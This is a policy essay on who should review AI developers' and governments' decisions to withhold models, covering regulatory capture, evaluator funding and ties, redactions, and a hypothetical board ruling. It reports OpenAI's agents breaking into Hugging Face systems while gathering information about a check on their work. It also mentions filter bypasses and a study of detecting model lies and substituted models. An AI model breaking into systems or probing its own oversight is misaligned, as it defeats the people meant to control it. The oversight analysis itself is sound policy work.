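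Besides upholding a restriction or releasing the model, a judge could send the decision back to officials and keep the restriction in place while they reconsider. The D.C. Circuit did this in Hesai's case, leaving the label in place while the Pentagon corrected its procedure. This approach would suit a model that might be dangerous. But a developer could win its case and still have its model switched off, so the judge should set a deadline for officials to decide again.

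## Independence from developers and from governments

None of the other candidates has protection as strong as a federal judge's life tenure, and their supporters disagree about whether developers or the government pose the greater danger. Critics of the current evaluators, such as Gyges, think reviewers will end up serving the developers. Loesel and the Center for American Progress, who agree on little else, worry more that officials will use a review to serve the White House.

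A reviewer close to Anthropic would probably approve of its November pause and disapprove of the June order, while one who answered to the Commerce Secretary would probably have approved the order. There is better evidence that reviewers are lenient towards companies that pay them than that they favour governments they answer to. But a politicised reviewer could do more damage at once, because a government can restrict any developer's models, while a developer can restrict only its own.

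### How capture happens

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A company with billions at stake will spend heavily to influence a rule. The public may lose more in total, but each person loses too little to contest it. In a dispute over a restricted model, the developer will send lawyers, while a hospital that could have used the model may not know about it.

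Stigler's theory is about money and votes, but honest reviewers who want neither can also be captured. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak argued that financial regulators adopted bankers' views partly because they identified with bankers, looked up to them and moved in the same social circles.

A developer can gain influence over a reviewer in several ways:

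- It pays the reviewer, who may lose the income by giving an unwelcome answer.
- It chooses the reviewer, so even an unpaid one has a reason to be agreeable if it wants another invitation.
- It is a possible future employer.
- Its staff include the reviewer's friends, partners or former colleagues.
- It holds the evidence, so the reviewer needs its cooperation and may come to see the problem as the company describes it.

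In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia measured the effect of future jobs on credit ratings. They studied analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Using other agencies' ratings as a benchmark, they found that the analysts had inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs. The analysts had not inflated the ratings of the other companies they covered, so general leniency does not explain the result.

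### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how auditors are chosen and paid comes from Gujarat, in western India, where plants with a high potential to pollute had to commission an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who sent the results to the state's pollution board. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe a different arrangement that they tested with the board.

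Their sample was 473 plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years they left about half of them, chosen at random, under the old system. For the other half they made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of doing the work properly.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
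4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems during the experiment and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

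The plants' emissions also fell by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the drop came from the worst polluters. An accurate report posed the greatest risk to these plants, because the board could close them or cut off their water and electricity.

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced the first three together. But it suggests that regular rotation, a common safeguard, is not enough. Gujarat already barred auditors from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but most of the reports on the dirtiest plants were false.

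The finding about incentives probably applies to AI evaluators, including conscientious ones. Rechecking would also work well for AI evaluations. A second team could rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests, as the engineers did with the readings, and the first team would not know in advance which tests would be rerun.

Other parts of the Gujarat scheme would be harder to copy. Checking a particulate reading against a legal limit leaves less room for honest disagreement than judging how much Mythos Preview would help an attacker. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors. With only a few AI developers and perhaps half a dozen qualified evaluators, random assignment would keep sending the same people back to the same companies. Plant owners all wanted their plants to look clean, but a developer defending a restriction might want a false report that its model is dangerous.

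### Bank examiners

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he cited bank supervision as a precedent. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar and dean at the University of Wyoming, thinks the comparison is too generous to the evaluators. Government examiners work inside large banks, see internal systems and can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or replace its managers. In extreme cases they can close it. Hill said that evaluators whom a company picks, restricts and can ignore look much like an internal compliance department, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese report on a CNBC story.

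Hill acknowledges that even with those powers, examiners have failed to prevent major collapses and have often been accused of being too close to the banks. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." In his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), based on interviews rather than measurements, Beim found that examiners avoided confrontation partly because they relied on the banks for information. AI evaluators would also be tempted to avoid confrontation, since a developer that feels ill-treated can become slow to answer questions.

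*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, has better data, though it covers ordinary bank examinations rather than resident examiners. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American banks on a fixed schedule, so the researchers could compare how the two rated the same bank. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. The state examiners' leniency seemed to come from concern for the local economy and, to some extent, from having fewer resources. The researchers found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking.

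This is consistent with the study of credit analysts, which looked at people who went to work for a company they had rated. Together, the two studies suggest that a reviewer discussing a job with a developer is a more serious problem than movement between the two professions in general.

A legal right to work inside a company protects examiners from the company, but not from a government that wants them to find less. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it. In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve blamed slow and timid supervision, which it traced partly to earlier policy changes that had encouraged a less assertive approach. Regulators have since limited examiners further with a new rule that narrows what they can criticise at banks. Travis Hill, who chairs the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, defended the rule as a way to focus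 oversight, according to Law360's *FDIC's Hill Says Supervision Rule Won't Tie Examiner Hands*. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap such limits because they could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic's criteria for independence, set out in its October announcement, exclude evaluators that depend on it financially or operationally. Its deal with Accenture seems to conflict with these criteria. Anthropic says it pays Accenture directly because the pooled or government funding it would prefer does not exist yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as Stanciuc reported, so its business relies on access to Anthropic's models. If Accenture reviewed a decision to withhold a model, it might side with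 Anthropic to protect its fee, or favor release so that it could sell services built on the model.

Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the problem, but it did not have to wait for other companies before acting. Meta funded its Oversight Board through a trust without any other platform contributing. Anthropic could put the money it now pays Accenture into a similar trust and let the trustees choose the evaluators.

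METR has kept more distance from developers. It is funded mainly by donations, and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. It uses significant amounts of free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. Gyges objects that tokens are worth money and estimates the value of METR's at many millions of dollars. METR could not test models without using them, so the tokens are better understood as access than as payment. But a developer that can withdraw the tokens has leverage over METR's research as well as its evaluations.

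METR's donors include Britain's AI Security Institute, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. These ties could affect its independence if METR reviewed a restriction that Britain or the EU had imposed, but they would give the US government little influence over METR.

Gyges also traces some of METR's funding back to Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. About $10 million of METR's recent funding came from a programme at RAND, a research organisation, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the RAND money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. Even if that is true, an indirect donor has far less control than a client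 who can cancel a contract, so the funding is a better reason for disclosure than for disqualifying METR.

### Friends, former colleagues and job offers

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. METR has only about 35 employees, so it may not be able to replace everyone who has such ties.

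METR also investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, according to Curi. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. If so, the investigator was not married to a board member during the investigation, but the outside investigators and OpenAI's directors still came from a very small circle. AI companies and safety officials respond that the field has always been close-knit, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to testing models.

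They are right about the skills, but current ties may still be harmful. METR's conflict policy has a sensible test, in which staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, applies this test to the whole field. He maps how billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, how those charities help create evaluators, and how staff move among all three. He asks how people would react if oil companies had the same connections to the groups that checked their pollution.

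That comparison is a fair point about public confidence, but it is weaker evidence that METR's findings are wrong. METR has been willing to embarrass Anthropic. Its review in May found that the company's argument about automated research was inadequate. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Still, the three METR researchers had based the review solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they depended on the company for their facts.

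METR has not always claimed the role that Amodei gave it. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight". It mainly wanted to develop the science of evaluation. METR thereby conceded part of Gyges' case, although its work inside Anthropic now goes well beyond the informal pilots that statement covered.

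Clearer rules would deal with some of these conflicts. In a second essay, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, goes through AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard. Its question about employment covers only staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It therefore misses people who have just left the company and people who are about to join it:

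- One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic before its stock-market listing was in talks with the company about a job. The checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.
- METR credited a recent OpenAI employee on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed OpenAI among others. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not show the earlier job.

METR disclosed the job talks, which is how Bak-Coleman learned of them. But disclosure is a weak remedy for such talks, since credit analysts in the same situation inflated their ratings. The evaluator should have withdrawn from either the assessment or the talks. For former employees, AEF-1 could adopt the rule used by the journal PNAS, which treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

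Disclosure rules cannot stop an evaluator from wanting to be invited back. In a September letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asked for protection from retaliation and access to a company's board, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). A developer could agree to both and still quietly decline to renew an evaluator's contract. That threat would be much weaker if someone other than the developer chose the next evaluator.

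### The UN's scientific panel

An international body might seem more independent of both the developers and any one government. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026. The Secretary-General proposed its 40 members and the General Assembly appointed them, with no more than two from any country. The panel does not review access decisions, but its assessments could influence the governments that make them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes the difficulty of satisfying both governments, which want science that takes account of political realities, and scientists, who need freedom from political influence to be credible.

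Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. The limit on nationality could not prevent this because it guards against domination by governments, not funders.

The panel's first brief was about the Hugging Face incident. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, complain that the brief treated the break-in mainly as a technical failure of the model and neglected OpenAI's responsibility as a company. They also criticise the panel's "structural opacity". A panel influenced by developers' funders might well choose that framing, but so might independent scientists who study misaligned models. Readers cannot tell from the brief alone which explanation is right, so the panel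 needs to publish its members' interests and how it chooses its subjects.

### Political control of CAISI

CAISI takes no fees from developers, but Rasser points out that the Commerce Secretary can dismiss its leaders at will. In June, Secretary Lutnick could therefore have dismissed the people best placed to tell him that the order he had signed against Anthropic was a mistake. Even without a threat, the director of an institute in that position knows which findings would be unwelcome.

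The institute's remit has also changed with the administration. In 2025 Lutnick renamed it CAISI, removing the word "safety", and its new duties included defending American companies against burdensome foreign rules. That September it published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI dominates. The tests may have been sound, but nobody outside can tell whether CAISI would have been allowed to publish the opposite result.

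The clearest reported case of interference is the June instruction to stop publishing, though Krikorian's opinion piece does not establish who gave it or why. The instruction may have had an innocent purpose, such as keeping details of a working jailbreak from attackers, although delaying publication of those details would have been enough for that. Because CAISI stayed silent, the public heard its opinion of Anthropic's safeguards only from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to pass on the favourable parts.

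Lack of money makes CAISI more vulnerable to pressure from both developers and the government. By Rasser's count, it has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped CAISI would need about $84 million a year. An institute this small relies heavily on developers' test results, and a cabinet secretary can cripple it with a budget cut that few people in Congress would notice.

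The White House may also influence private evaluators. Some officials think existing groups are too close to the leading AI companies, and one told Curi that the companies should agree among themselves on what they want. If officials decide which auditors developers can hire to meet the administration's December deadline, they could exclude an auditor that is too close to developers, or an honest one whose findings they dislike.

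### Complaints from a rival

Rasser calls a system in which unvalidated corporate claims, such as Amazon's report in June, dictate public outcomes "the very definition of capture". That is too strong for what is known about this case. Amazon sells Anthropic's models and is one of its largest investors, so the shutdown cost Amazon money. Officials who act on one company's report, even hastily, are also not necessarily serving that company.

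The weakness Rasser describes is still real. Competitors have the skill to find flaws in each other's models and a motive to exaggerate them. A reviewer should accept their reports, which are some of the best evidence available, but it should disclose who supplied each report and have someone with no stake in the result reproduce the finding.

A developer's rivals can also have interests in an evaluator. AEF-1 prohibits the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly forbid control by a competitor. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which is working inside OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Heart specialists have a stricter rule for writing medical guidelines. An expert with ties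 to a company whose product competes with one under discussion can join the debate but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

### Which remedies have evidence

The only package of remedies supported by a large randomised trial is the one used in Gujarat, which combined pooled fees, random assignment and rechecks. An AI scheme should probably adopt all three rather than only the cheapest. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, the scheme could draw at random from those with no recent ties to the developer and give the rechecks to whoever is drawn second. If a government department ran the pool, evaluators would depend on the government for their pay while reviewing its orders. A trust funded by compulsory contributions from developers, with trustees from outside both government and the developers, would be safer.

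The bank study supports having more than one reviewer look at the same case. If state examiners had been the only reviewers, nobody could have measured their leniency. Britain's AISI could similarly check CAISI's work by rerunning some of its tests, since it has access to many of the same models and no obligation to the Commerce Secretary. The British government has reasons to stay on good terms with Washington, so AISI would be checking CAISI's measurements more than American policy.

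The finding that credit analysts favoured companies they were about to join indirectly supports cooling-off periods. Barring evaluators from joining a developer for a year after reviewing it would make such favours less valuable. It would also deter some good candidates, because people with the right skills can earn far more at a developer. Removing evaluators from an assessment while they are in job talks with the developer has much smaller drawbacks and deals with the worst cases, so it should come first.

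Fixed and staggered terms are meant to stop one president or minister from replacing everyone at once. The closest evidence comes from central banks, where *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, though countries that dislike inflation may simply be more willing to grant independence. Fixed terms also protect reviewers only if they can be enforced. President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics during her four-year term in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report. That year the Supreme Court also let him remove members of two independent agencies while they challenged their dismissals, although the law said he needed a good reason. A reviewer outside the executive branch would be less exposed to presidential dismissals than a new agency,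 whatever terms Congress set.

Dividing appointments among several bodies is plausible but largely untested for this purpose. Congress, the courts and a scientific academy could each choose some members of a review board, so that neither the White House nor the developers controlled a majority. However, shared appointments can leave seats empty. The Federal Election Commission, whose members need both a presidential nomination and the Senate's consent, lost its quorum in 2025 after several members left. A board that has to rule on a shutdown within ten days cannot wait for politicians to agree on a replacement, so its members should serve until their successors take office.

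## Seeing confidential evidence and publishing reasons

A reviewer with no ties to the developers or the White House still needs to see the evidence, most of which is secret. If the reviewer publishes only a verdict, the public has to trust the reviewer much as it had to trust the developer.

Anthropic wrote in October that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could be used by malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see the material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". The dispute is mostly about how much evidence should accompany the conclusions, and who decides.

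### Who holds the evidence

A ruling on a restricted model could need six kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Who holds it | Main reason for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with and without its safeguards | The developer | Theft and misuse |
| Results of capability tests | The developer, and any institute or evaluator that ran its own | They can point to unpatched flaws |
| Performance of the safeguards | The developer | Attackers could learn which requests get through |
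| Applications for access, and the reasons for refusals | The developer, and sometimes officials | Applicants' security details |
| Internal deliberations | The developer's managers and directors, or officials | Commercial plans, legal risk and candour |
| Threat reports | Intelligence agencies, and companies that find a flaw | Sources and methods |

Nobody holds all six. In June, Amazon had the jailbreak report, Commerce had its own reasons for acting on it, and Anthropic had the models but says it had only a verbal description of the problem.

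A reviewer also needs to know what other developers' models can do, including unreleased ones. METR may know, because it tests unreleased models for several developers, but it promises each of them confidentiality. Under the rules METR described in February, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by an animal codename. Under the same rules, staff should avoid saying, outside official communications, that no lab has a model close to being able to do a particular task. A review body would need each developer's permission, or a legal power, to use one company's secrets in a ruling about another.

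Collecting secrets in one place also makes a reviewer a more attractive target. In March, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. A developer can reasonably hesitate to hand over a dangerous model, but it can usually address the risk by keeping the model on its own servers and letting the reviewer use it there.

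### Levels of model access

A reviewer with "black-box" access can send a model requests and read its replies, as a customer does. "Grey-box" access adds some of the numbers behind a reply, such as the probability the model assigned to each word. "White-box" access adds the values the model computes in its hidden layers, the intermediate steps between a request and a reply.

How much each level helps depends on the question, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found by simulating audits. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to play the auditor. They then varied how far into a model the probe could see, how many queries it got and how large it was, running each combination 64 times. The probes had three tasks:

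1. Estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 simple models for this test.
2. Detect cheating by a developer that answers a query with the model's response to a different input. This test used 1,500 simple models.
3. Detect lies told by four large language models.

For the first task, deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was large enough. The model's answers already contained the information, so the auditor mainly needed more of them.

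Access mattered much more for catching a cheating developer. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only final answers scored about 0.5, however many queries they had. The raw score behind each answer added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input 0.05.

In the lie-detection test, almost all the benefit came from giving the probe access to a first hidden layer, which added 0.13 on average. A probe with that layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 for a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. A probe with both the layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. But the probes mostly learned to recognise the kind of lie they had trained on. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on familiar lies and only 0.67 on new kinds. One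 new kind was a model falsely denying that it knew the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions, which a reviewer would particularly want to catch when trying to find out what a withheld model can do.

The first two tasks used toy models with five inputs, and none of the three measured how dangerous a model is. Still, the results suggest that reviewers should say what they want to find out before they ask for access. An outside team could have repeated Anthropic's June comparison with only black-box access to several models, provided the filters were off. It would need deeper access to check whether a developer had passed off another model's answers as those of the withheld one. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company unwilling to give deeper access could sometimes offer more queries or computing power instead. That would work for repeating the comparison but not for detecting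 a substituted model.

Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests are especially useful when the evidence is secret, because a second reviewer can check the first reviewer's results without anyone publishing the details.

### The dispute over publication

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to rivals.

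The talks covered two ways to prevent leaks. Employees could watch evaluators work, or evaluators could be barred from working at two developers at once. Watching would probably do more harm, because staff are less likely to admit a mistake to an evaluator when a colleague from management is in the room. A ban on working at two developers is easier to defend for individuals than for whole organisations, because banning organisations would prevent the comparisons between companies that make an evaluator most useful. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so no blanket ban seems to be in force.

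The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk, as another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters. For instance, the amount of computing power behind a model's latest improvement would interest a competitor and anyone trying to predict how dangerous the next model will be.

Under the terms that Anthropic announced two days after the Reuters story and OpenAI announced in November, the companies gave up control of the verdict but kept much of their control over the evidence through redactions.

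### METR's November report

The first big test of Anthropic's terms came on November 5, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment covered the speed of Anthropic's research rather than an access decision, but a review of a withheld model would face the same problems. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

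METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR that the redacted information was confidential and could speed up other developers. Under a transparency approach METR published on October 14, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they removed.

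METR also wrote that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. That sounds much broader than the narrow redactions in the October announcement, but the work had started in August, so an earlier agreement may explain the difference.

The public evidence is noticeably weaker than the conclusion. On Anthropic's index of model capabilities, METR estimated that progress had sped up 1.9 times, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Readers can't tell how much the hidden evidence should raise their estimate from 1.4 towards 2. They also can't see the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, which Anthropic redacted,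 according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The redacted report was still useful. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version, used the public one to argue that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra pointed out that the company's stock-market filing that week had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

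METR's access also exposed a difference between what Anthropic published and what it wrote privately. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private data that one indicator implied 1.97. The public sentence was hardly a lie, since it matched Anthropic's central estimate, which the company thought more likely too high than too low. But it left out how close the estimate was to two. A developer defending a restriction could round a similar figure up, and only a reviewer who had read the private version would notice.

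A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's report. White (2026) refused on December 4 in a letter headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, calling the missing information highly commercially sensitive. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same heading. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing such material but argued that this was no reason to withhold it from a committee reading in confidence, and he asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

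Byrne has the stronger argument. Anthropic's worry about accelerating its competitors is about safety as well as commerce, since a faster race would make the risk worse. That worry justifies secrecy towards the public and other developers, but sharing the report with a committee that keeps it confidential would not accelerate competitors. Anthropic would need to argue that the committee might leak, which White did not do. In the United States, Mowshowitz thinks the redactions were acceptable in exchange for the report but wants Congress to subpoena the company for the rest.

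### Statements about redactions

The easiest safeguard is for the reviewer to state whether the redactions hid anything that mattered. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, for example, Sato listed the cuts and said none had affected METR's conclusions. The cuts were details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Such a statement reveals no secrets, and a company that cuts important evidence has to expect the reviewer to mention it.

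However, readers cannot check the statement, and reviewers use their own judgement about what matters. In its spring report on four developers, METR admitted that deciding this was a "subjective judgment call" and that it had left out some interesting supporting detail without flagging each cut. It also acknowledged that needing good relations with the companies had influenced the project's design, including a "silent exit option", which apparently let a company withdraw without publicity. If a developer could withdraw silently from a review of its own restriction, the public would see only the reviews that developers were willing to finish.

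Reviewers should also say whether each redaction was justified, because otherwise the company is the only judge of that. In March, METR (2026) read Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and included the redactions in its review. But when METR assessed the company's argument about automated research, it did not consider whether Anthropic was right to keep the supporting evidence private (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*).

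### Reading rooms

Reviewers could also read the evidence on the holder's premises. In American patent cases, experts often inspect a rival company's source code this way, on a computer with no internet connection. The closest example in AI is the investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, according to Mint Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). They concluded that the agents had been gathering information about a check on their work that OpenAI never ran. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators said it had cut nothing important to their conclusions.

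A company is more likely to let reviewers read its files on site than to send them elsewhere, and the investigation shows that a few days of reading can produce a new explanation. But the company decides what the reviewers see. Goyal and colleagues point out that the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. Being unable to query the model would be a serious handicap in a dispute over withholding it, because reviewers could read transcripts of other people's tests but could not see how the model would respond to their own.

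Strict secrecy about what people read can also defeat the purpose of letting them read it. In 2016, members of the German parliament could read a draft trade agreement between the EU and the United States in a supervised room at the economy ministry, for two hours at a time and without phones. They could not discuss the contents publicly, so their visits did little to reassure anyone who distrusted the negotiations. That May, Greenpeace published 248 pages of the negotiating documents anyway.

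### Cleared advocates and closed hearings

A company facing a government restriction may have a right to answer the unclassified evidence but not the classified part. Britain deals with this by appointing special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who argue for the excluded person. Parliament created the role in 1997 for deportation cases, and in 2013 it allowed civil courts to hear secret evidence in a similar way. The procedure has four main steps:

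1. The advocate meets the excluded person and reads the open evidence.
2. The advocate reads the secret evidence, and from then on can normally communicate with that person about the case only with the court's permission.
3. In a closed hearing, the advocate challenges the secret evidence and argues that more of it should be public.
4. The judge gives an open judgment and, if necessary, a closed one.

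The judge therefore hears from an advocate who has read the secret evidence and is trying to find flaws in it. But the advocate cannot ask the client about the most damaging claims, which weakens the challenge. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, must at least be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions.

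Technical cases would make this weakness worse. Anthropic's best argument in June was that even its small Haiku model could write the same exploit. A lawyer who had read a classified description of the exploit would probably not have thought to test Haiku and could not have asked Anthropic. An advocate in an AI case should therefore work with a cleared engineer and be able to run tests. A cleared advocate could also represent a hospital that a developer had turned away, reading the developer's files without revealing its secrets to the hospital.

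Governments sometimes demand a closed hearing when they don't need one. In 2009 the British Treasury barred financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, over concerns about Iran's nuclear programme. When the case reached the Supreme Court in 2013, the government persuaded the judges to hold the court's first closed session. The court struck down the restriction. Lord Neuberger wrote afterwards that nothing the judges read in secret could have affected their reasoning. A review body should make the party that wants secrecy explain, item by item, why an open summary would not be enough.

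In American criminal courts, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets prosecutors replace a classified document with an unclassified summary if the defendant can mount substantially the same defence with it. If prosecutors refuse to disclose evidence that the defence needs, the judge can dismiss the charges. An AI review body could similarly give no weight to evidence that officials refuse to summarise. This rule would be fair when a government orders the shutdown of a model already on sale, but reckless if it forced the first release of a model whose dangers were hard to describe safely.

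### An example of a public ruling

A ruling can be fairly specific without helping attackers. Suppose a developer has given an invented model, Model A, to 20 organisations and withheld it from everyone else. After a hospital network complains, a review body might publish this:

> 1. The board reviewed the decision to withhold Model A from general release and the refusal to give it to the hospital network.
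> 2. The danger is that people with little training could use the model to find and exploit unknown flaws in common business software.
> 3. Two teams tested Model A for nine days, with its filters on and off, and gave the same tasks to four models already on sale. The board also read the developer's test results, the minutes of two meetings and all 63 applications. Officials declined to summarise one intelligence report, so the board gave it no weight.
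> 4. With the filters off, Model A completed 31 of 50 tasks. The best of the other models completed 6. With the filters on, Model A completed 4, but testers found a way past the filters.
> 5. The board removed the tasks, the names of unpatched products and the applicants' security details. It considers these cuts necessary, and they hide no evidence against its conclusions. The developer also asked the board, for commercial reasons, to remove the scores in paragraph 4. The board refused because readers could not assess the ruling without them.
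> 6. The board finds, by four votes to one, that the withholding is justified for 60 days, or until another model on general sale completes 25 of the tasks. The dissenting member would allow 30 days, because the filters already stop most users.
> 7. The refusal was not justified, because the developer accepted two organisations with weaker security than the hospital network's. The developer should reconsider the application within 14 days.

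An outside expert could challenge this ruling without seeing anything confidential, for example by arguing that nine days is too short, that 50 tasks are too few, or that the four comparison models were badly chosen. The hospital network also learns why it won. Without the numbers in paragraph 4, readers would have to trust the board's claim that the model was unusually dangerous.

The ruling confirms to attackers that a way past the filters exists, which may encourage people with access to look for it. The board might therefore delay publishing the sentence revealing this until the developer has fixed the problem. Attackers learn very little by comparison from the phrase "common business software". Anthropic was more specific when it announced Mythos Preview and named OpenBSD.

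Each redaction should also have an end date. The product names could become public once the makers had fixed the flaws, and the tasks once other models could complete them. By late May, maintainers had patched few of the flaws that Anthropic reported this spring, so the wait might be long. The board would therefore need to review old redactions regularly, or most would become permanent by default.

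## Expertise, speed and binding force

The hypothetical ruling on Model A relied on two teams that tested the model for nine days. Few organisations other than the developers could supply even one such team. CAISI, AISI and METR, three of the best placed, have only about 165 staff between them.

### Staff, money and pay

| | CAISI | AISI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 30 | About 100 | About 35 |
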